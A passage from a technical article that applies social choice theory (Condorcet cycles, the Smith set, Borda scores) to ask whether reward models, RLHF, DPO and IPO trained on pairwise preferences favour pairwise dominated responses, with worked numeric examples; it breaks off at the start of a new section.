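# Do alignment methods trained on pairwise preferences avoid dominated responses?

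## Pairwise comparisons and what counts as a dominated response

A large language model is a program that replies to text with more text. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of existing writing, then adjust it so that its replies suit the people who will read them. This adjustment is the main practical form of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions. Much of it relies on pairwise comparisons, in which a person reads two replies to the same question and says which is better. Comparisons are convenient because people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can describe it in advance, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

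People also disagree, so a training method has to turn many conflicting judgments into one model. Voting systems face a similar problem, and researchers have begun to borrow from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions. An old concern in that field is that an option can win overall despite losing its head-to-head contests. The same thing can happen with a language model. Suppose a majority prefers every response in a leading group to some response outside it. Whether a model trained on those people's comparisons still produces the outside response depends on how the training works.

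### From comparisons to a trained model

A *prompt* is what the user sends, either a single question or the whole conversation so far, and a *response* is the text the model returns. The model chooses its words partly at random, so one prompt can lead to many different responses. The model's *policy* is its probability distribution over responses to a given prompt. To gather data, developers show two responses to the same prompt to an *annotator*, a person who marks the one they prefer. Sometimes the annotator ranks a longer list, and the developers break the ranking into pairs. Either way, each record holds a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

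In the best-known pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these records serve to fit a *reward model*, a separate program that gives every response y a number r(y). Fitting it requires some assumption about how numbers turn into choices. The standard one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that y is preferred to z is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

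P(y ≻ z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Equal rewards give a chance of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 about 0.95.

With the reward model in hand, developers adjust the policy π so that its responses earn a high average reward. They do not let it chase reward freely. They keep a copy of the model as it stood before preference training, the *reference policy* π_ref, and subtract a penalty that grows as the new policy moves away from that copy. For a single prompt, the training maximises

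(average of r(y) when y comes from π) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over responses of π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is zero when the two policies coincide and positive otherwise. The whole subtracted term is the *KL penalty*, and τ sets its strength. The larger τ is, the closer the model stays to the reference policy and the less the rewards affect it. According to Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, τ is typically small in practice. Some newer methods train directly on the pairwise preferences, without a reward model, but they usually keep the reference policy and a similar penalty.

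The comparison with voting has limits. In an election, the candidates are fixed and each voter can rank them all. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) list what changes when annotators replace voters. The possible responses are unlimited, and each annotator sees only a small part of them. Only a few annotators see any given response, and they may not represent the wider public. The reward model must then score responses that nobody has judged. Dai and Fleisig therefore separate two problems: how to generalise from the collected judgments to new text, and how to combine judgments that conflict. A method could fail at either. The theory of dominated responses mostly assumes that the first problem is solved. It covers what a method does when there is one prompt, a finite list of responses, and full knowledge of the whole population's opinions about them.

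### The preference matrix and Condorcet cycles

In that idealised setting, the population's opinions form a table called the *preference matrix*. Its entry P(y≻z) is the share of the population that prefers response y to response z. The two shares for a pair sum to one, and by convention P(y≻y) is one half. A response y *beats* z when P(y≻z) is above one half. The *margin* of y over z is P(y≻z) minus P(z≻y), so a majority of 60 to 40 has a margin of 0.20. Exact ties complicate nearly every statement in the subject, so the definitions below follow Liu and colleagues in assuming there are none, which is always true if an odd number of people give their opinion.

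In this model, each person ranks the responses from best to worst. Even when each person's preferences are consistent, the majority's may be inconsistent, and three people are enough to show this. Suppose a user asks whether to repair or replace an old boiler. Response X answers in one sentence, response Y works through the costs, and response Z recommends calling an engineer.

| | First | Second | Third |
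|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Y | Z | X |
| Chloe | Z | X | Y |

Ana and Chloe prefer X to Y, so X beats Y with a share of two thirds. Ana and Ben prefer Y to Z, and Ben and Chloe prefer Z to X. Each person's ranking is defensible, but the majority preferences form a *Condorcet cycle*, in which each response beats the next and the last beats the first. The cycle is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician who studied it. Liu and colleagues use the same pattern, with thirds of a population in place of the three individuals. When responses form a cycle, no set of scores can place every response above the ones it beats.

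Cycles can be longer than three, but Liu and colleagues prove that a longer cycle always contains one of length three. If the shortest cycle had more than three members, its last member would either beat its second or lose to it. If the last beat the second, leaving out the first member would give a shorter cycle. If the second beat the last, the first, second and last members would form a cycle of three, which is also shorter. Either case is a contradiction, so the shortest cycle has three members. Checking triples is therefore enough to find out whether a matrix has any cycles. Cyclic preferences occur in real data, but how common they are among language model responses is an empirical question.

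### Winners, losers and the Smith set

A *Condorcet winner* is a response that beats every other, and a *Condorcet loser* is one that every other response beats. A matrix has at most one of each and may have neither, as in the boiler example, where every response wins one contest and loses one. A matrix can contain a cycle and still have a Condorcet winner, because the cycle may be among the responses that the winner beats. Liu and colleagues give a case with four responses in which three form a cycle, with majorities of 51, 51 and 54 per cent, while the fourth beats those three with 53, 52 and 51 per cent. If there is no Condorcet winner, however, there must be a cycle. Every response is then beaten by some other, and because the list is finite, moving repeatedly from a response to one that beats it must eventually lead back to a response already visited.

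Even when no single response beats all the others, there may be a group whose members each beat every response outside it. The *Smith set* is the smallest non-empty group of this kind. Such a group always exists, because the full set of responses qualifies when there is nothing outside it to beat. The smallest one is unique because, of any two qualifying groups, one must contain the other. Otherwise each group would have a member that the other lacked, and those two responses would have to beat each other, which is impossible. When a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only member of the Smith set.

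A response is *pairwise dominated* when it lies outside the Smith set. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a training method as *Smith consistent* when its solutions put probability only on the Smith set.

"Dominated" has other meanings in the literature that are easy to confuse. A response is *unanimously dominated* (economists say Pareto dominated) when there is another response that everyone prefers to it. The corresponding requirement for voting rules is unanimity, under which a rule should rank a above b if every individual prefers a to b. Dai and Fleisig adapt this requirement to reward models. In another sense, a response y is *covered* by x when x beats both y and every response that y beats.

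A Condorcet loser is always pairwise dominated. All the other responses beat it, so they form a group whose members beat everything outside the group. The Smith set is the smallest such group, so it lies within this one and excludes the Condorcet loser. Pairwise domination in turn implies covering. If x is in the Smith set and y is outside it, then x beats y. Anything y beats must also be outside the Smith set, so x beats that too.

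Unanimous domination also implies covering. If everyone prefers x to y, then anyone who prefers y to some third response w also prefers x to w, because individual rankings are transitive. So at least as many people prefer x to w as prefer y to w, and x beats every response that y beats.

However, neither pairwise domination nor unanimous domination implies the other. Suppose we add to the boiler example a response X′, which is X with a spelling mistake, and Ana, Ben and Chloe each rank it immediately below X. All three prefer X to X′, but X′ still beats Y, which beats Z, which beats both X and X′, so the Smith set contains all four responses. The definition of Smith consistency alone therefore does not prevent a model from producing X′, even though everyone prefers the corrected version. Conversely, a response can fall outside the Smith set by losing to each member of the set with 48 or 49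 per cent of the vote, so it need not be unanimously rejected.

### The partition into successive groups

If we remove the Smith set, the remaining responses have their own Smith set, which we can remove in turn, and so on until no responses are left. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, there is exactly one way to divide the responses into groups S₁, S₂, …, S_k so that every member of an earlier group beats every member of a later one, and each group is either a single response or has a Condorcet cycle through all its members. S₁ is the Smith set.

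In outline, the proof has two cases. If the matrix has no cycle, there is a Condorcet winner. We set it aside, find the winner among the rest, and continue until all the responses are ranked in a single order. If there are cycles, we take a longest one and consider any response y outside it. If y beat some members of the cycle and lost to others, then somewhere along the cycle a member that beats y would come directly before a member that y beats, and inserting y between them would make a longer cycle. So y either beats the whole cycle, which places it above, or loses to all of it, which places it below. A response below the cycle also cannot beat one above it, because the path from the higher response through the cycle to the lower one and back would again be a longer cycle. The cycle therefore forms its own group, and the same argument applies to the responses above it and to those below.

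For uniqueness, Liu and colleagues count wins. Let there be n responses, s of them in the Smith set, with s at least two. Each member of the Smith set beats all n − s outsiders and at least one fellow member, which makes n − s + 1 wins or more. An outsider can beat only other outsiders and has at most n − s − 1. The members of the Smith set thus have the most wins of all, and they stand together at the head of a list that orders the responses by wins. Liu and colleagues use this order in a procedure for finding the set:

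1. Count how many other responses each response beats, and list the responses from most wins to fewest.
2. Start a set S with the first response on the list.
3. Go down the list. For each response in S, find the lowest-placed response that beats it. If that one lies outside S, enlarge S to include everything on the list down to it. S only ever grows.
4. Stop on reaching a response that is not in S, or the end of the list.

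At that point no response outside S beats any response inside it, so S is the Smith set. Finding it takes time that grows with the square of the number of responses. Repeating the procedure on the remaining responses gives the full partition, in time that grows with the cube of the number of responses.

### A five-response test matrix

Five responses are enough to tell many training methods apart. Each entry in the *test matrix* below is the share of people who prefer the row response to the column response.

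| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| E | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 per cent to 40. All three beat D by a margin of 0.04 and E by slightly more, and D beats E by 0.90. A, B and C therefore have three wins each, D has one and E has none. The procedure starts with A, finds that C beats it, and enlarges the set to A, B and C. Neither D nor E beats any of these, so it stops. The Smith set is {A, B, C}, the full partition is {A, B, C}, {D}, {E}, and D and E are pairwise dominated. There is no Condorcet winner. E is the Condorcet loser; D is not, since it beats E. A, B and C each cover both D and E, and no response is unanimously dominated. The direction of the majorities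 conflicts with their size in this matrix, because D loses three of its four contests but wins the fourth by far more than it loses the others.

The matrix would be a poor test if only people with inconsistent preferences could produce it. If everyone has a consistent ranking, the matrix must meet a simple necessary condition. For any three responses u, v and w, one or two of the statements "u over v", "v over w" and "w over u" are true in each person's ranking. Averaged over a population, the sum P(u≻v) + P(v≻w) + P(w≻u) must therefore lie between 1 and 2. In the test matrix, the cycle through A, B and C has the sum 1.80. No cycle is more extreme than A over D, D over E and E over A, which has the sum 0.52 + 0.95 + 0.45 = 1.92. Reversing a cycle gives 3 minus its sum, which also stays within the limits.

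For up to five items, this condition is sufficient as well as necessary. For more items it is not sufficient, and the exact conditions soon become unmanageable. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues knew of no complete list of inequalities for more than seven items when they wrote *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017), and they cite a lower bound of 488,602,996 inequalities for eight items.

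With five responses one can also simply write down a suitable population. Take 1,500 people in four camps:

| People | Ranking of the responses |
|---|---|
| 780 | A, B and C on top, then D, then E |
| 45 | D on top, then A, B and C, then E |
| 600 | D on top, then E, then A, B and C |
| 75 | E on top, then D, then A, B and C |

Within each camp, four fifteenths of the people rank the three as A, B, C, four fifteenths as B, C, A, and four fifteenths as C, A, B. The remaining three fifteenths divide equally among the reversed orders: C, B, A; B, A, C; and A, C, B. Nine fifteenths therefore prefer A to B, the required 60 per cent, and the same share prefers B to C and C to A. The 780 people in the first camp are the 52 per cent who prefer A, B and C to D. Adding the second camp gives the 55 per cent who prefer A, B and C to E. Only the last 75 people rank E above D.

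The shares could also come from people without fixed rankings. The value a person sees in each response may instead vary at random, with the person picking whichever response has the higher value at that moment. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) restates a 1960 result of Block and Marschak that such random values produce exactly the same matrices as mixtures of rankings.

Whenever a model would produce D or E, it could produce A, B or C instead, and more people would welcome the change than regret it. Shi and colleagues find it natural, for this reason, to want an aligned model to stay within the top group. But this aim is disputed. The majority against D is only 52 per cent, and D is the first choice of 43 per cent of this population, more than twice the share of any other response. (The matrix does not determine that share, since a different mixture of rankings yields the same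 matrix and makes D the first choice of 48 per cent.) Halpern and colleagues contrast pairwise dominance with breadth of acceptability, which credits a response for doing well against many alternatives even if another response beats it directly. Some training objectives are also designed to keep majority-losing responses, so that the people who want them sometimes get them.

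## Reward models fitted by the Bradley–Terry loss

No set of rewards can reproduce a Condorcet cycle, so a population whose preferences contain one cannot satisfy the Bradley–Terry model. Developers fit the model anyway, and the fitted rewards then rank responses by some other rule. This rule is easiest to find if we assume unlimited comparisons, so that the recorded shares equal the preference matrix, and an *unrestricted* reward, which can give each response any number independently of the rest. If a pairwise dominated response gets the top reward even under these assumptions, collecting more data of the same kind will not help.

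### The loss and the Borda score

A *loss* is a quantity that fitting makes as small as possible. When an annotator prefers y to z, the Bradley–Terry loss for that comparison is −log σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ is the logistic function. It is near zero if y already has a large lead in reward and grows if z has the lead. Suppose developers draw both responses of each pair independently from one distribution μ, such as the output of an earlier model. The average loss is then

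L(r) = − Σ_y Σ_z μ(y) μ(z) P(y≻z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero. A pair y, z appears in the sum twice, once in each order, and adding the two contributions gives the derivative with respect to r(y):

μ(y) Σ_z μ(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y≻z)]

For every response that μ can produce, it follows that

Σ_z μ(z) P(y≻z) = Σ_z μ(z) σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is the *Borda score* of y, the average share of people who prefer y to a response drawn from μ. The right side is the fitted model's prediction of this average. The model therefore gets each response's average right, even though it can be wrong about any individual pair.

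Let f(t) = Σ_z μ(z) σ(t − r(z)). The right side of the equation above is then f(r(y)), with the same f for every y. Each term of f increases with t, so f is strictly increasing. One response therefore has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for RLHF, with every pair equally likely to be compared. Their loss also includes a small penalty, (λ/2) Σ r(y)², which ensures that a minimum exists even when people are unanimous. The penalty only adds a multiple of t to f, so the argument still works. The Borda order is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, whose eighteenth-century voting rule gives an option points for every option ranked below it. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo, with later rediscoveries by Bradley and Terry and by Ford,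 all of whom assumed that the preferences came from a Bradley–Terry model. Under that assumption the theorem is harmless, because one response beats another exactly when its true reward is higher, and the majority, reward and Borda orders coincide.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) say the assumption is sure to hold if, for each prompt, one source generates the preferred response and another independently generates the rejected one. Developers meet this condition when they synthesise comparisons from a "good" and a "bad" generator, but usually not when they ask a varied population. Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not given to the reward model as input, most obviously the annotator's identity.

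### The test matrix with all pairs sampled equally

For the test matrix, we add up each response's shares against the other four. Including its share of one half against itself would add 0.50 to every sum and not change the order. The fitted rewards solve the equations above. Only differences between rewards matter, so we can set the shared reward of A, B and C to zero.

| | Borda sum | Fitted reward | Borda sum without E | Fitted reward without E |
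|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (each) | 2.07 | 0 | 1.52 | 0 |
| D | 2.39 | 0.26 | 1.44 | −0.08 |
| E | 1.40 | −0.56 | | |

D gets the highest reward, although A, B and C all beat it. The fitted model predicts that 57 per cent of people prefer D to A, but the true figure is 48. It also predicts that 69 per cent prefer D to E (the true figure is 95) and that 64 per cent prefer A to E (the true figure is 55). The errors cancel within each row, as the first-order condition requires.

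The errors fall where they do because of what the loss measures. Pukdee and colleagues show that minimising it amounts to finding the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences, where distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted shares for a pair, averaged over pairs according to how often annotators compare them. Reversing the majority for A over D gives a divergence of only about 0.015, because 48 and 57 per cent are close. Predicting 69 per cent where the truth is 95 gives about 0.21. Raising D's reward reduces the large error while increasing the others only slightly, and the loss has no extra penalty for predicting the wrong majority.

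If we remove E, D falls from first place to last, even though nobody's preferences among A, B, C and D have changed. D led because of its comparisons with E, which loses to every other response. Without E, the model now correctly predicts every majority preference involving D.

D still has some merit. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as choosing compromises that no group strongly objects to. In the population of 1,500 people that produces the test matrix, nobody ranks D last, whereas 45 per cent rank A, B or C last. They also note the common complaint that the rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. Whatever D's merits, a method that selects it is not Smith consistent.

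### A Condorcet winner that loses

The test matrix contains a cycle, but dominated responses can also come out on top when the majority has a clear favourite. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three colours and five people. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the first choice of a majority and beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But red has the highest Borda total, which counts one point for each colour a person ranks lower. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2.

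Red wins because all five people prefer it to green. A Bradley–Terry fit to these preferences predicts that about 58 per cent of people prefer red to blue, but 60 per cent actually prefer blue to red. The Smith set contains only blue, so red is pairwise dominated. As with E, removing green reverses the result. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use this case to show that, under the standard method, an irrelevant option can determine which of two others wins.

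Lopsided votes do not directly show how strongly people feel. If 95 per cent of people prefer D to E, each of them may still care very little. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which one response has the highest average value and wins every majority vote, yet the fitted reward ranks another above it. Response a is worth 10 to 60 per cent of people and nothing to the rest. Response b is worth 3 to 90 per cent and 1 to the rest, and response c is worth 2 to everyone. On average a is worth 6, b 2.8 and c 2. Response a also beats each of the others with 60 per cent of the vote. But b beats c with 90 per cent, which gives b a Borda score of 0.60 against 0.57 for a, so the fitted reward ranks b above a.

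Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that annotators under a Borda rule can have a reason to misreport their preferences. In the colour example, suppose the two people who like red best really prefer blue to green. If they say so, blue wins with 8 points to red's 7. If they claim to prefer green to blue, the totals become those of the example above and red wins.

### From rewards to policies: RLHF and DPO

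The reward model is only an intermediate product. For a reward r and a KL penalty of strength τ, the best policy has a closed form,

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see this, rewrite the objective, average reward minus penalty, as τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π\*.

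Training therefore multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that increases with its Borda score. How far this favours D depends on τ. If the reference policy gives the five responses in the test matrix equal probability, then at τ = 1 the trained policy produces D 27 per cent of the time, A, B and C about 21 per cent each, and E 12 per cent. At τ = 0.1, it produces D 82 per cent of the time and almost never produces E. Without any penalty, it produces only D. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this limiting case the maximal Borda rule.

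Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. It might seem to escape the problem, since it never computes a reward. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the method starts from the closed form above and solves it for the reward:

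r(y) = τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z

The Bradley–Terry loss contains only differences between rewards, so the awkward term τ log Z cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. For a comparison in which the annotator preferred y to z, it is

−log σ( τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − τ log(π(z)/π_ref(z)) )

The DPO loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with the reward written in terms of the policy. Every reward function, up to an added constant, corresponds to exactly one policy, so both forms of the loss have the same minimum. Given unlimited data and an unrestricted policy, DPO therefore reaches the same π\* as RLHF with a KL penalty. On the test matrix, it raises the probability of D by a larger factor than that of any other response.

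### IPO and the fixed opponent

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. Azar and colleagues proposed it partly because DPO can overfit, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes as too little regularisation. If everyone in the data prefers y to z, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the reward gap between them grows. The gap therefore grows without limit, and the policy's probability of producing z goes to zero however large the regularisation strength τ is.

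IPO maximises a win rate directly. The policy competes against a fixed opponent distribution μ, and the objective is the average of P(y≻z), with y from the policy and z from μ, minus the usual KL penalty. For a comparison in which y won, its loss is

( log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(z)/π_ref(z)) − 1/(2τ) )²

We can recover the solution in the same way as before. Write s(y) for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), draw both responses from μ, and set the derivative with respect to s(y) to zero:

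Σ_z μ(z) [ s(y) − s(z) − (2P(y≻z) − 1)/(2τ) ] = 0

So s(y) equals a constant plus the Borda score of y divided by τ, which means that

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(Borda(y)/τ)

The Bradley–Terry fit passes the Borda score through a logistic curve to obtain a reward, while IPO uses the score directly. The two rank responses identically whenever they use the same μ. IPO does prevent the gap from growing without limit. If everyone prefers y to z and those are the only two responses, IPO raises the odds of y over z by a factor of exp(1/(2τ)), or about 148 at τ = 0.1.

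On the test matrix with equal sampling, the Borda scores are 0.578 for D, 0.514 for each of A, B and C, and 0.380 for E. From a uniform reference policy at τ = 0.1, IPO produces D 37 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for DPO. At τ = 0.01, IPO produces D over 99 per cent of the time. Both methods favour D, but IPO favours it less strongly at a given τ.

Accounts of IPO differ on which distribution supplies the opposing responses. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) says it is the reference policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) distinguishes the reference policy from the sampling distribution, μ. This seems more accurate when developers train on comparisons between responses from some other model. In that case, the reference policy sets the probabilities from which training starts, and μ determines the score.

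A more general family, ΨPO, applies a non-decreasing function Ψ to P(y≻z) before averaging over opponents. According to *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), IPO is the case where Ψ leaves P(y≻z) unchanged, and RLHF and DPO are the case where Ψ is the inverse logistic function, which converts probabilities to log-odds. The correspondence with RLHF and DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model. If the model is correct, the log-odds of y against z are r(y) − r(z), and averaging over z gives r(y) up to a constant. Otherwise, the average log-odds and the fitted reward are different quantities. On the test matrix, D leads A by 0.48 in average log-odds and by 0.26 in fitted reward.

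### Which pairs the developers sample

The results so far depend on μ, and μ is a choice of the developers, or a by-product of their choices, that has nothing to do with what people prefer. Let E make up a share e of the responses in the data, and let A, B and C appear equally often. D's Borda score minus A's is then

0.40e − 0.02(1 − e)

which is positive when e is above 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. D gains 0.40 relative to A whenever the opponent is E, and it loses 0.02 on average against the rest. If the model that generates the comparisons writes E more often than once in 21 attempts, D gets the top reward. If it writes E less often than that, D ranks below all three members of the Smith set.

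By the same calculation, a second round of training can push the policy in the opposite direction from the first, even when people's preferences haven't changed. Suppose the first round uses equal sampling and τ = 0.1, as above. It raises D to 82 per cent of responses and leaves E at about one in 4,000. If the developers then collect fresh comparisons between the new model's own outputs, E almost never appears in the data, and A, B and C lead D in Borda score by about 0.02. The second round would therefore reduce D's share.

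All this assumes that every response meets the same mix of opponents. Developers can also choose pairs in other ways, for instance by always setting one model's outputs against another's. Let q(y,z) be the frequency of each pair. The first-order condition becomes

Σ_z q(y,z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y≻z)] = 0

for every y. Predicted and actual averages still agree, but each response now has its own set of opponents. The function f in the proof differs from one response to the next, and the rewards no longer follow a single Borda score.

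### What still holds

Whichever pairs annotators compare, the fit never gives a Condorcet loser the top reward, as long as they compare that response with at least one other. Suppose a Condorcet loser y did have the top reward. Every predicted win rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) would be at least one half, since no opponent has a higher reward. But every actual win rate P(y≻z) is below one half, because y loses to every other response. The predicted and actual win rates therefore can't have the same weighted average, as the condition above requires.

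The argument still holds with the small penalty on the size of rewards, which adds λr(y) to the condition. If we sum the conditions over all responses, the terms for each pair cancel, so the rewards must add up to zero and the highest cannot be negative. If a Condorcet loser had the highest reward, the left side would therefore still be positive. By symmetry, a Condorcet winner never gets the lowest reward. IPO has the same property, with linear terms in place of logistic ones.

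This explains why E never comes first in the test matrix, whichever pairs the developers use. However, the theorem does not cover D, because D beats E. A Condorcet loser can also still rank above members of the Smith set. In an example with four responses, F beats G and G beats H with 51 per cent, H beats F with 80 per cent, and all three beat L with 51 per cent. Under equal sampling, the Condorcet loser L has a Borda sum of 1.47, while F, which belongs to the Smith set, has 1.22.

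A response x that everyone prefers to y has the higher Borda score and the higher reward when the two meet the same opponents, because x does at least as well as y against every third response. Accordingly, in Kim and colleagues' comparison of voting rules, the maximal Borda rule satisfies unanimity, which they call Pareto efficiency. Covering does not guarantee a higher score or reward, because a response can cover another and still beat some opponents by less, as A covers D but beats E by much less than D does.

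If developers sample comparisons unevenly, a Bradley–Terry model can rank a response above one that everyone prefers to it. In the boiler question, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one, and all three people place X′, a misspelt copy of X, directly below X. Suppose the developers compare only X with Z, Z with Y, and Y with X′. The winner of each comparison gets two thirds of the votes, which the model represents as a lead of log 2, or about 0.69. Z is therefore 0.69 above X, Y is 0.69 above Z, and X′ is 0.69 above Y. These scores fit every comparison in the data perfectly, but they put X′ 2.08 above X, so the model predicts that eight people in nine prefer the misspelt copy.

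Adding a few direct comparisons between X and X′ does not correct this. If the other three pairs share the rest of the data equally, X′ keeps the higher reward until comparisons with X make up a tenth of the total. The chain is contrived, and developers who draw both responses from one model will come close to the even mix that protects unanimity. But a team that selects pairs to save on annotation has no such assurance. (Restricting the reward to a few features of the text can break unanimity too, even with complete data, and fitting to majority-vote labels changes the rule altogether.)

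### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often give the same answer in many wordings. The reward model scores each wording as a separate response, so an answer with many wordings counts many times as an opponent. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that adding a single copy of a response can change which response gets the top reward. In their example, 40 per cent of people rank a over b over c, 30 per cent c over a over b, and 30 per cent b over c over a. Each person chooses with some randomness, picking a response over the next one in their ranking at odds of ten to one. The Borda sums, which here include one half for each response's comparison with itself, are as follows.

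| | One copy of c | Two copies of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 1.41 | 1.91 (each copy) |

Response a gets 45 per cent of the vote against c, and b gets 64 per cent against c. With a second copy of c, both results count twice, which is enough to put b ahead of a even though the copy adds no information about what anyone prefers. Developers can find and merge exact copies before training, but rewordings are harder to catch.

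Procaccia and colleagues call a method *robust to approximate clones* if adding a response sufficiently close to an existing one changes the fitted rewards arbitrarily little and gives the two responses nearly equal rewards. The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit does not have this property. To fix this, they represent responses as points in a space and give each response y a weight w(y), the fraction of the space closer to y than to any other response in the data. They then multiply the loss for each pair y, z by w(y)w(z) and the penalty on each reward by w(y).

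Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights on a square with responses at three of its corners. The response at the middle corner has weight 0.25 and the other two have 0.375 each. Adding a fourth response next to one of the outer two reduces the old response's weight to 0.025 and gives the new one 0.395. Together the pair have 0.42, up from 0.375 for the single response, while the other two responses lose only a few hundredths in total. As the new response moves closer to the old one, the pair's gain and the other responses' losses shrink to zero, and they prove that the fitted rewards then converge as well.

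Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the language model gpt-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three kinds of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the ordinary loss, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward on the original data, but descriptions about art did once the data included additional near-duplicates. With the weighted loss, the averages hardly changed. The experiment used one prompt and simulated annotators, and the researchers say it does not indicate how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice. They add that ordinary answers to such a prompt may not divide so sharply by topic.

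The theorem assumes that people are nearly indifferent between responses that lie close together. X and X′ would be close in most representations of text, yet everyone prefers X, so the guarantee does not cover them. The theorem also assumes many comparisons for every pair, but developers often generate a new pair for each annotator, so a response may appear only once. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first. Halpern and colleagues point out that the weights depend on how one represents the text, how one measures distance and which space of possible responses one assumes, so developers still have to decide which responses count as close, even though they no longer have to detect duplicates.

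It matters more for dominated responses that the repaired method is still a Borda rule. Procaccia and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by their weighted win rate, Σ_z w(z) P(y≻z), which is the Borda score with w in place of μ. If the five responses of the test matrix occupy equal parts of the space, every weight is one fifth and D still gets the top reward. Red also still beats blue in the colour example under equal weights. Rewording E a hundred times no longer helps D, but E now counts in proportion to the share of the space it occupies, even if the model almost never produces it. If A, B and C have equal weights, D gets the top reward whenever E occupies more than 1/21 of the space.

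## Changing the labels, the loss or the features of a reward model

Reweighting the comparisons does not change the Borda rule, so D can still rank first in the test matrix. Developers can also change the label they record for each pair, the loss that turns labels into rewards, or the features the reward model uses to distinguish responses.

### Majority verdicts as labels

Developers can replace each share P(y≻z) with a label for the majority's verdict, 1 if y beats z and 0 if it doesn't, and fit the Bradley–Terry model to these labels. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this by weighting each term of the loss by an indicator of the majority's choice. The Borda theorem still applies, but to the new labels. With all pairs sampled equally, a response's average label is the fraction of opponents it beats, so the fitted rewards rank responses by their number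 of wins, which is *Copeland's rule*. In the test matrix, A, B and C have three wins each, D has one and E has none, so D drops from first place to fourth.

The whole Smith set always ranks first, because each member beats every outsider, while outsiders beat only other outsiders. Each member therefore scores higher than any outsider as long as developers draw both responses independently from the same distribution μ, even an unequal one. A model that writes E constantly no longer lifts D in the ranking. For the same reason, a response that covers another gets the higher reward, so this fit also respects unanimous preferences. Selective pairing can still make the fit fail, as it did with the misspelt X′ in the boiler example.

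The fitted rewards, however, have no finite values. A recorded share of 1 has the same effect as a unanimous preference, so the gaps between successive groups of the partition grow without limit. Inside a cycle, each response also loses to another, which keeps the gaps finite, and A, B and C end up with equal rewards. Adding the penalty (λ/2) Σ r(y)² to the loss makes the rewards finite again. With the loss summed over the ten pairs of the test matrix, A leads D by 2.2 at λ = 0.1, by 3.9 at λ = 0.01 and by 5.7 at λ = 0.001. The lead depends on λ, not on how many people prefer A to D. With λ = 0.01, a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, the trained policy produces D 0.7 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent under the ordinary labels.

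The verdicts discard the margin, since 52 per cent and 95 per cent both become 1. They also make the result depend on the majorities that are hardest to measure. Developers would need about 1,700 annotators for the pair A and D alone to have a 95 per cent chance of getting its verdict right. A panel of five prefers D to A 46 per cent of the time. If every comparison gets its own panel of five, D has 2.39 expected wins and A has 2.13, so D still gets the top reward. A, B and C overtake D only when the panels reach 25 people.

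### One annotator per comparison

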